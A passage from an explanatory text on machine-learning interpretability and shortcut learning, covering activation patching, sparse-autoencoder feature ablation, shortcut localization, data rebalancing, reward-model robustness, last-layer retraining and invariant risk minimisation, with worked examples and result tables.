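to the output. The contribution is zero for every photograph, so cars have no effect. But if a researcher takes a photograph without a car and copies in only the value of a from a photograph with one, a is 1 and b is 0. The output rises by 1, and the researcher finds a large indirect effect of cars through a neuron that never transmits one.

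Patching a direction instead of a whole neuron can cause the same problem. Suppose p is +1 with a car and −1 without one, q is 0 for every photograph, and the output equals q. A researcher looking for the "car direction" might choose (1, 1)/√2, which is halfway between the p and q axes. Copying the component along this direction from a photograph with a car to one without changes (p, q) from (−1, 0) to (0, 1). The output changes from 0 to 1, although the presence of a car in a photograph doesn't affect q.

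In both examples, the researcher can detect the error by also copying all the layer's activations at once, which reproduces the state for a photograph with a car and leaves the output unchanged. An indirect effect much larger than the total effect is therefore a reason for suspicion, though it can also arise when two pathways that the network regularly uses cancel each other out. The dispute about impossible inputs to Shapley values concerns the same problem, but with inputs instead of internal activations. Patching a component shows what it can do, but further evidence is needed to show what it does for ordinary inputs.

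### A profession classifier that learned gender

Marks and colleagues looked for features inside a model without deciding in advance what they would be. Single neurons are hard to interpret because most respond to several unrelated things. The researchers therefore used *sparse autoencoders*, networks that learn to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few features drawn from a much larger set:

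x = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + b + ε.

Each vᵢ is a direction, fᵢ is how active that feature is for the current input, b is a constant, and ε is whatever the autoencoder fails to reproduce. Most of the fᵢ are zero for any one input. To ablate a feature, a researcher sets its fᵢ to zero and leaves the rest of the sum unchanged.

As a test case, the researchers used Pythia-70M, a small language model, to build a classifier that reads a short biography and decides whether the person is a professor or a nurse. In the training data, every professor was a man and every nurse was a woman, so gender and profession fitted the labels equally well. The researchers then edited the classifier with a method they call SHIFT.

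1. **Find the features that matter.** They estimated how much the classifier's performance on the training biographies would change if each feature were zero. An exact answer would take a separate run for every feature, so they approximated it from the slope of the output. This left 67 features.
2. **Interpret them.** They looked at the passages that activated each feature most and at the words whose probabilities changed most when they removed it. They judged 55 features irrelevant to profession, such as ones that promoted words associated with women.
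3. **Ablate the irrelevant ones.**
4. **Retrain, if necessary.** They could train the edited classifier further on the same biased data to recover lost accuracy.

They tested the result on equal numbers of male professors, male nurses, female professors and female nurses. In the table, "matches gender" is how often the output agrees with the label the person's gender would suggest. A classifier that uses only profession would score 50% on this measure.

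| Classifier | Matches profession | Matches gender | Accuracy on worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 features ablated | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| Ablated and retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 neurons ablated, chosen with balanced data | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The original classifier relied mostly on gender. Ablating the features removed nearly all of that reliance, and after retraining, the classifier performed almost as well as one trained on balanced data. The people who judged the features supplied the information that the training data lacked.

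The usual objection to removal is less serious here. Damage to the representation of profession would have lowered accuracy, but accuracy rose by almost 27 points. The result supports the claim that the classifier relied on gender mostly through the ablated features. It doesn't show that each of the 55 features represents only gender. The method can also miss anything the autoencoders failed to capture, and the errors ε accounted for 1% to 15% of the variation in the activations.

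*Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) repeats the test on three language models with a faster way of selecting features. This method matched and sometimes slightly exceeded SHIFT's accuracy on profession, kept agreement with gender close to 50%, and needed fewer features. The edit therefore works on models other than Pythia-70M, but the task is still a choice between two professions with one known shortcut.

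### Features that look separate but have side effects

If a feature represents only gender, changing it should leave everything else unchanged. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, tested whether sparse features are this specific. They generated about 380,000 sentences labelled for four concepts: voice (active or passive), tense, sentiment and domain (such as news or fantasy). They trained several kinds of sparse autoencoder on the activations of Pythia-70M and the larger Gemma-2-2B.

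The features looked well separated by the usual measures, which are based on association. Most were informative about only one concept, although each concept was typically spread over about ten features.

The researchers next took the feature that correlated most with each concept value, such as "positive sentiment" or "past tense", and *steered* it, setting it to five times its highest normal activation. Probes on the model's final layer measured how the log-odds of every concept value changed. The selectivity of a feature is

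selectivity = effect on its own concept value / sum of effects on the values of other concepts.

Average selectivity ranged from 0.25 to 0.84, depending on the model and the autoencoder. At 0.25, the side effects total about four times the intended effect, though they are spread over several other values. A few features were much more selective than average.

Mueller and colleagues also steered two features together and compared the combined effect with the sum of their separate effects. The combined effect matched the sum almost perfectly, with R² between 0.98 and 1.00. Features can still have large side effects when their effects add up this way. For example, if one feature raises sentiment by 2 and tense by 1, and another raises sentiment by 1 and tense by 3, steering both raises sentiment by 3 and tense by 4. The features don't interact, but each changes both concepts. So even if two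 features occupy separate parts of a network, a researcher may not be able to use them to change one concept without changing the other.

The test probably exaggerates the problem for milder interventions. Five times the highest normal activation is far outside the usual range, whereas ablation sets a feature to zero, its value for most inputs. Also, probes on the last layer measured the side effects, and some of those changes may not affect the output. Still, the experiment is a good reason to measure several concepts after an edit, as Marks and colleagues did with profession and gender.

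### Where in a network a shortcut arises

Knowing which layer to edit would help an engineer change a shortcut. In *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025) studied this question in four image architectures, each divided into six blocks of layers. They changed the blocks by training them on different data instead of editing their activations, so their results concern how training creates a shortcut.

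In one experiment, they blended a clearly visible handwritten digit into the corner of each small photograph. In the clean version of the data, the digit was random. In the skewed version, it almost always indicated the photograph's category. A ResNet-18 trained on clean data misclassified 4.3% of clean test images, and one trained on skewed data misclassified 25.3%. The researchers divided up this increase of 21 points in two ways:

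- **Encoding the shortcut:** train the early blocks on clean data and the later ones on skewed data. The part of the increase that disappears is the early blocks' contribution to encoding the shortcut.
- **Forgetting the core features:** train the early blocks on skewed data and the later ones on clean data. The part that remains is the early blocks' contribution to forgetting the core features.

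Adding one block at a time gives the share for each position in the network.

| ResNet-18, digit shortcut | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Block 4 | Block 5 | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding the shortcut | 2% | 11% | 26% | 46% | 16% | 0% |
| Forgetting the core features | 0% | 1% | 2% | 2% | 19% | 76% |

The last figure means that training only the last layer on clean data would remove about three quarters of the extra errors, lowering the error rate to roughly 9%. The earlier blocks still encoded much of what the network needed to recognise the objects, but the last layer made little use of it, so "forgetting" is a slightly misleading name. Vasudeva and colleagues found the same when they retrained the last layer of a network that had relied on digits and ignored vehicles.

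No single block was responsible for the shortcut. When the researchers varied one block at a time, the six blocks' shares added up to 144% for encoding and only 11% for forgetting. The blocks' contributions depend on one another, so no block has a fixed share.

The location of the encoding also depended on the shortcut and the architecture. In a small vision transformer, the second and third blocks did about 80% of the encoding of the digit. When the shortcut was a person's gender and the label was hair colour, the fifth block did 59% of the encoding. An engineer therefore can't assume that the same layer will be the right one to edit in every network.

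### Training concepts to carry the effect

All these methods examine a network after ordinary training or compare differently trained versions of it. Rountree, Verma and colleagues (2026) instead made mediation analysis part of the training objective in *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models*. Their system, CCW-Net, converts the activations of an existing network into one vector for each named concept, such as "climb" or "dive" for an aircraft. Each vector's length is close to 1 if the concept is present and close to 0 if it is absent. A final component calculates the output from these vectors alone.

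In addition to the usual losses for the task and the concept labels, training penalises three kinds of failure:

- **Sufficiency:** the separate contributions of the concepts that are present should add up to the correct output.
- **Independence:** the contributions of all the concepts should add up to their combined effect.
- **Necessity:** replacing the vector of an absent concept with one typical of its presence should not change the output.

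An optional fourth penalty stops a few of the present concepts from carrying the whole effect.

The researchers tested the system on flying and driving by swapping concept vectors between similar inputs and measuring how far each swap moved the output. For photographs of birds, they set each concept to absent in turn. The table shows how much of the total effect came from concepts that were present. They compared the system with an earlier concept network on flying and driving, and with a standard *concept bottleneck model* on birds. A concept bottleneck model first predicts concepts, then predicts the label from them.

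| Task | CCW-Net | CCW-Net without the three penalties | Comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following another aircraft | 94.5% | 88.1% | 50.0% |
| Driving round a track | 89.8% | 87.5% | 33.1% |
| Identifying 200 bird species | Not tested | 91.3% | 41.6% |

The comparison models predicted between 90% and 98% of the concept labels correctly. On the aircraft task, two of the four concepts were always present, so one would expect 50% if the effect were spread evenly over all four. A display of the concepts the earlier network had detected would have described the flight accurately but would not have reliably shown what moved the controls.

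Most of the improvement came from the architecture. The mediation penalties added 6.4 points for the aircraft and 2.3 for driving, where the difference was within measurement uncertainty, and the researchers did not use them for the birds. The driving model had a much larger error in imitating the expert's actions than the earlier network (0.042 compared with 0.0015), though both completed the track.

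The necessity penalty is open to question. If the "climb" vector causes the aircraft to climb, inserting it during a dive should change the output, but the penalty discourages that change. The sufficiency and independence penalties are easier to justify as descriptions of a faithful explanation.

Rountree and colleagues point out that the percentages measure the effect of the concept vectors on the output, not the effect of anything in the input. A vector labelled "has a yellow belly" could respond to the foliage behind the bird if yellow bellies and that foliage often appear together in the training photographs. It would still carry its full share of the effect, and only changing the belly or the foliage would reveal the mistake. Errors in the labels cause a related problem. When the researchers made 10% of the aircraft labels wrong, the share of the effect carried by the concepts that were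 present fell from 97% to 72% in their ablation tests, while the accuracy of the concept predictions hardly changed.

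## Changing the training data and retraining

Editing an input can show that a network relies on a feature, but not how it came to rely on it. Penzel and Denzler's unbiased network, for example, responded somewhat to a dog's fur colour for unclear reasons. The response might come from a correlation in the training data, from pretraining or from a flaw in the edits. A researcher can test whether a correlation is responsible by changing it in the training data, retraining the network and measuring the reliance again.

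### Retraining as an experiment

The intervention here is on the training data. It has four steps.

1. **Choose one correlation**, such as the one between the type of bird and the background.
2. **Make versions of the training set in which its strength differs.** The number of images, the share of each label and the other correlations should stay the same as far as possible.
3. **Train several networks on each version**, using the same recipe and different random seeds.
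4. **Measure reliance in every network**, either with edited inputs or with inputs on which the two features disagree.

If a classifier's average reliance on a feature rises and falls with that feature's correlation with the label in the training data, the correlation contributed to the reliance. Any reliance that remains after the correlation is removed must have another source. The average must be taken over training runs with several random seeds, because chance alone can change what a network relies on, as it did with McCoy and colleagues' BERT models.

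Waterbirds suits this experiment because researchers can change which backgrounds go with which birds without altering the birds. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) trained a ResNet-50 on three versions of the dataset. The table shows accuracy on the worst group, first on ordinary test images and then on images with a plain grey background.

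| Background matches bird in training | Worst group, ordinary backgrounds | Worst group, grey background |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (chance) | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |

Accuracy on ordinary backgrounds falls by more than 50 percentage points between the first and last rows. The versions of the training data differed in how they paired birds with backgrounds, so the correlation between bird and background produced most of the network's reliance on the background.

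Correlations in natural photographs are harder to change. In COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs, 99% of the pictures with a tennis racket also contain a person. Discarding racket pictures until only half contained a person would leave about two of every hundred. A researcher can edit pictures instead, but the edits may create new correlations.

### Tennis rackets and grey boxes

*Finding and Fixing Spurious Patterns with Explanations* (Plumb, Ribeiro and Talwalkar, 2021) describes SPIRE, a method that combines input edits with retraining. Before retraining, a network trained on COCO detected 86.6% of the rackets in photographs with people and 41.2% in photographs without people. When the researchers covered the people with grey boxes and left the racket visible, the network's prediction changed 63% of the time.

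SPIRE adds equal numbers of several kinds of edited photograph to the training set. If it added only the covered photographs, a grey box would become a perfect sign of a racket, because all of those photographs contain one. The table shows how SPIRE's method works for a made-up set of 200 photographs.

| Photograph contains | Original | After SPIRE | Edited photographs added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racket and person | 90 | 90 | None |
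| Racket only | 10 | 90 | 40 with the person covered, 40 with a racket pasted in |
| Person only | 10 | 90 | 40 with the racket covered, 40 with a person pasted in |
| Neither | 90 | 90 | None |

People now appear equally often with and without rackets. Half of the photographs with a grey box contain a racket, as do half of those with a pasted object, so neither kind of edit predicts the label.

If the two objects rarely appear together, SPIRE's edits become correlated with the main object. Suppose 10 photographs contain both objects, 90 contain only the main object, 90 contain only the other object and 10 contain neither. SPIRE can still make the objects independent, but every photograph with a grey box then lacks the main object and every one with a pasted object contains it. Plumb and colleagues measured accuracy only on unedited photographs, so a network could not score well just by learning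 to recognise the edits.

Retraining reduced the average gap in racket detection between photographs with and without people by about 31%. Across all 29 patterns that retraining was meant to correct in COCO, the average reduction was 14%, so much of the reliance probably remained. The gap is also an imperfect measure, because a method could close it by making the network worse at detecting rackets next to people.

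Plumb and colleagues also ran a controlled version of the retraining experiment. For each of 13 pairs of objects, they drew training sets of 2,000 photographs in which each object appeared half the time, and varied how often the two appeared together. For eight pairs, accuracy on balanced data fell as the correlation grew stronger, whether positive or negative. For the other five, even a near-perfect correlation reduced accuracy little or not at all. The training sets contained different photographs, so other features of the scenes may have changed along with the correlation.

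They conclude that a correlation is neither sufficient nor necessary for a network to rely on a feature. The five pairs are good evidence that it is not sufficient. The evidence that it is not necessary comes from pairs such as toothbrushes and people. People appear in 54% of COCO photographs with a toothbrush and in 54% of all COCO photographs, yet covering the people changed the toothbrush prediction at least 40% of the time. But people and toothbrushes could still be correlated among photographs of bathrooms or in the pretraining data, and the grey boxes used to cover the people might themselves have changed the prediction.

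### Rewritten answers for reward models

SPIRE needs outlines of the objects in each picture. No such outlines exist for the features of a chatbot's answer, and developers of reward models may not know which shortcuts to look for. In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) therefore edit the features that should matter. Their method, Crome, adds two kinds of examples to the pairs of answers that a reward model normally trains on.

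- **Better and worse versions:** Gemini 2.0 Flash lists qualities that matter for the question, such as factual accuracy, and rewrites an answer to improve or damage one of them. The label says that the better version should win.
- **Ties:** two answers appear under an unrelated question, and the label says that neither should win.

If Δ is the difference between the scores of the two answers and σ(Δ) = 1/(1 + e^(−Δ)), the losses are

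preference: −log σ(Δ)

tie: −½ [log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ)].

The loss for a tie is lowest, at 0.69, when the scores are equal. It rises to 1.13 if either answer is ahead by 2 points.

The ties are included because a rewrite that makes an answer clearer may also make it longer. Length and clarity then go together under the original question, so the reward model could learn to reward either. Neither answer is useful for an unrelated question, so the pair is labeled a tie, and a model that still scores the longer answer higher incurs a higher loss.

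But a reward model could fit both kinds of example and still favor longer answers, as long as length didn't affect its scores for answers that are irrelevant to the question. Testing on relevant answers is therefore more informative. reWordBench does this by paraphrasing such answers or adding text that shouldn't affect their quality. In one comparison, Crome was more accurate than RRM, an earlier method that also adds training examples, on 21 of 23 such changes. But relative to accuracy on the unaltered answers, Crome's accuracy fell by 19.8% and RRM's by 21.5%, so most of Crome's advantage seems to come from being more accurate to begin with. With Gemma-2-9B as the underlying model, Crome scored 87.8% on the unaltered benchmark, compared with 82.5% for RRM and 81.2% for ordinary training.

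Crome is more a remedy than a causal test. It changes many correlations at once and adds judgements from another language model, so a better score doesn't show which correlation caused the problem. One comparison does isolate the effect of including tied or otherwise neutral pairs. Versions with these pairs did better than a version without them.

Gemini's writing style could also become a shortcut, much as corrected typos distorted the single-rewrite estimates that RATE was designed to fix. Crome partly prevents this by labeling improved rewrites as better than the original and damaged ones as worse. But if one kind of rewrite is much more common after filtering, the style of the rewrites will predict the label.

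### Retraining only the last layer

In the Waterbirds table, all three networks classified about 94% of the worst group correctly when the background was grey. Even the network trained on data where the background always matched the bird had learned to recognise the birds, but the background often had a larger effect on its output. Kirichenko and colleagues found that the network's output for a picture was close to the sum of its outputs for the bird alone and the background alone.

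They therefore kept every layer except the last, which computes a weighted sum of the features that earlier layers extract. They trained a new last layer on a small set of examples in which every combination of label and shortcut was equally common. The table shows the effect on four datasets. The average accuracies weight each group by how common it was in training.

| Dataset | Shortcut | Worst group, before | Worst group, after | Average, before | Average, after |
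|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Background | 74.9% | 92.9% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| CelebA (hair colour) | Gender | 46.9% | 88.3% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| MNLI | Words such as "no" and "never" | 65.9% | 74.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
| CivilComments (toxic comments) | Mention of a social group | 55.6% | 70.1% | 92.1% | 87.2% |

These results suggest that ordinary training often learns the core feature but gives it too little weight. Vasudeva et al. and Tsoy and Konstantinov reached similar conclusions with other shortcuts. But a new last layer is a probe, so its success doesn't show that the original network used the core feature. The test with grey backgrounds is better evidence of use because it kept the original last layer.

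Sometimes the core feature is missing or hard to recover. Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks on images with a handwritten digit above a car or truck. A new last layer could recover the vehicle with high accuracy when the digit matched the label 95% or 99% of the time, but not when it always matched.

Texture is another partial exception. Retraining only the last layer of a ResNet-50 on Geirhos and colleagues' redrawn images raised its shape bias from 21.4% to 34.0%, while training the whole network on those images gave a shape bias of 81.4%. Most of that difference must come from what the earlier layers learn.

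Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, tried the method on the skin photographs in which coloured patches appear only beside harmless moles. Accuracy on cancers without a patch rose from 64.4% to 85.8%, but accuracy on harmless moles without one fell from 94.3% to 77.7%. Some neurons that the new layer used responded to the mole or cancer in photographs without a patch, but to the patch in photographs with one. The evidence about these neurons comes from activation maps, which Le and colleagues acknowledge may be inaccurate.

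Le and colleagues' retrained network recognised 98.6% of cancers with a patch, 13 percentage points more than without one. If it ignored patches, the two figures should be about equal. The archive has no cancers with patches, so they had pasted patches into cancer photographs for both the retraining and the test. The new layer may have learned that a pasted patch means cancer, which would be the same problem as with SPIRE's grey boxes.

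### How the corrections compare

Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, compared five ways of correcting a network that already relies on a shortcut:

- **Last-layer retraining** on balanced data.
- **Group DRO**, which trains all the layers and gives more weight to groups with a high loss.
- **P-ClArC**, which finds the shortcut's direction in the activations, removes it and fine-tunes the later layers.
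- **RR-ClArC**, which fine-tunes the network with a penalty for responding to that direction.
- **CFKD**, which edits images until the network's prediction flips. A teacher then judges whether the true label changed. If it didn't, the edited image joins the training set with its original label.

They used nine image datasets. Eight had only 800 training images each, including eight for each rare combination of label and shortcut. The table averages their results over all nine, with correct group labels for the methods that need them.

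| Method | Average accuracy across groups | Accuracy on worst group |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 64.7% | 22.3% |
| Last-layer retraining | 68.8% | 35.8% |
| Group DRO | 71.3% | 48.4% |
| P-ClArC | 75.2% | 47.9% |
| RR-ClArC | 78.9% | 60.5% |
| CFKD | 84.1% | 63.4% |

CFKD had the highest average accuracy across groups on six of the nine datasets, but the comparison favours it. Its teacher was a network trained on balanced data, which stood in for a human expert, and both Delzer and Bender had worked on CFKD before. On one set of tissue images, CFKD left average accuracy unchanged but lowered the worst group's accuracy from 42.1% to 36.2%, and they could not find out why.

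Last-layer retraining was at a disadvantage on eight of the nine datasets. Kirichenko and colleagues recommend retraining the last layer on new data, but on these datasets Delzer and Bender reused 32 of the original training images. The network usually classified all of these correctly already, so they provided little training signal. On the ninth dataset, which had 372 images for this step, the method raised average accuracy from 72.5% to 82.7%, close to CFKD's 83.9%. The table is therefore better evidence of how well the methods correct a network with very little data than of which method is best in general.

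Each dataset also had only one starting network, and eight datasets had just two validation images for each rare group, so chance could easily change the ranking of methods with similar scores.

All the methods except CFKD also require knowing which images contain the shortcut. Delzer and Bender tried to identify these images automatically by grouping similar heatmaps. This worked well for simple shortcuts such as a bright background, but in a dataset where hair colour correlated with gender, the groups often reflected the colour of the background instead.

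Elisha, Barkan and Koenigstein (2026), in *Concept-Guided Fine-Tuning*, train the network so that its heatmaps highlight meaningful parts of the object, such as a bird's beak, without changing the correlations in the data. They found that without a term to preserve the original predictions, the heatmaps closely matched the desired regions but accuracy fell severely. A network can therefore learn to produce the right heatmap without classifying well, so reliance still needs to be measured again after the heatmap improves.

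### Looking for what stays the same

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues proposed in 2019, tries to avoid shortcuts that nobody has named. It needs training data from several *environments*, such as different hospitals, in which the shortcut's correlation with the label varies. The network has a part Φ that extracts features and a final classifier w. If Rₑ is the average loss in environment e, the objective is

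minimise Σₑ Rₑ(w ∘ Φ)

subject to w minimising Rₑ(w′ ∘ Φ) over all possible classifiers w′, for every e.

The features must therefore be ones for which the same final classifier is best in every training environment. In the main example, a digit's shape matched the label 75% of the time in both training environments, while its colour matched 90% of the time in one and 80% in the other. A classifier that uses colour should be 90% confident in the first environment and 80% confident in the second, so no single classifier is best in both. A classifier that uses shape should be 75% confident in both. On a test set where colour matched the label only 10% of the time, ordinary training reached about 17% accuracy and IRM about 67%.

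The constraint is hard to compute, so the practical version replaces it with a penalty:

Σₑ [ Rₑ(Φ) + λ · (slope of Rₑ(w · Φ) at w = 1)² ].

Here w is a single number that scales the output. The slope is zero if making the outputs slightly more or less confident would not reduce the loss in that environment.

Two theoretical papers soon found serious problems with IRM. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020), proved for a linear model that IRM can fail unless there are more environments than dimensions of shortcut features. To see why, suppose, with new made-up figures for the cows and camels, that the ground matches the animal 90% of the time in one region and 80% in another, while the sky matches it 80% and 90% of the time. Neither correlation is stable alone. But if the two are independent given the animal, both are right 72% of the time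 and both are wrong 2% of the time in each region, so when they agree, the odds that they are right are 36 to 1 in both regions. A classifier that uses only the number of these cues pointing to a cow passes IRM's test exactly, but fails in a third region where both correlations reverse.

In *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021), Kamath, Tangella and colleagues showed that the practical version of invariant risk minimization can miss the stable feature even in simple problems modelled on the coloured digits, and can then do worse than ordinary training in a new environment.

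IRM also did poorly on benchmarks. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, who had both helped develop IRM, compared it and other methods with carefully tuned ordinary training in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020). Across seven image datasets, no method beat ordinary training by more than about a point. Delzer and Bender describe later benchmark results as mixed, with ordinary training sometimes matching or beating the specialised methods.

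### Causes of the output and causes of the label

Part of IRM's appeal was the idea that a feature that causes the label should keep predicting it when other correlations change. Nastl and Hardt tested a direct version of this idea in *Do Causal Predictors Generalize Better to New Domains?* (2024). For each of 16 prediction tasks in areas such as health, employment and education, they picked out the features that plausibly cause the outcome. They then trained one set of models on those features and another on all the features, and tested both in a domain that neither had trained on.

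The models trained on every feature were more accurate than those trained only on the causal features that Nastl and Hardt had chosen, in all 16 tasks and in both the original and new domains. Their accuracy didn't fall more between domains either. Methods designed to find stable or causal features did no better than ordinary models trained on those causal features.

One likely reason is that a dataset rarely records all the causes of an outcome, while the outcome's consequences can predict it very well. Suppose the recorded causes allow 70% accuracy in every domain, and a consequence allows 90% in the training domain and 80% in others. A model limited to the causes is more stable but less accurate in all these domains. It would be more accurate only in a domain where the consequence's accuracy fell below 70%. Nastl and Hardt tested differences between real domains, so a model limited to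 causes might still be more accurate under larger changes. Someone also had to judge which features were causes, although the findings still held when Nastl and Hardt allowed for mistakes in that judgment.

Finding out what causes a model's output is therefore a separate aim from making the model use what causes the label. Changing the hormone level in a sample would show that the pregnancy test from the opening section relies on that level, even if the experimenter didn't know what causes pregnancy. A rule that allowed the test to use only causes of pregnancy would exclude the hormones and make the test much worse.

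Restricting a model's inputs to causes of the label does not show which of those causes the model uses. A loan model trained only on income and existing debt might depend almost entirely on income, and someone would still have to change each input and see how the output changes to find out.
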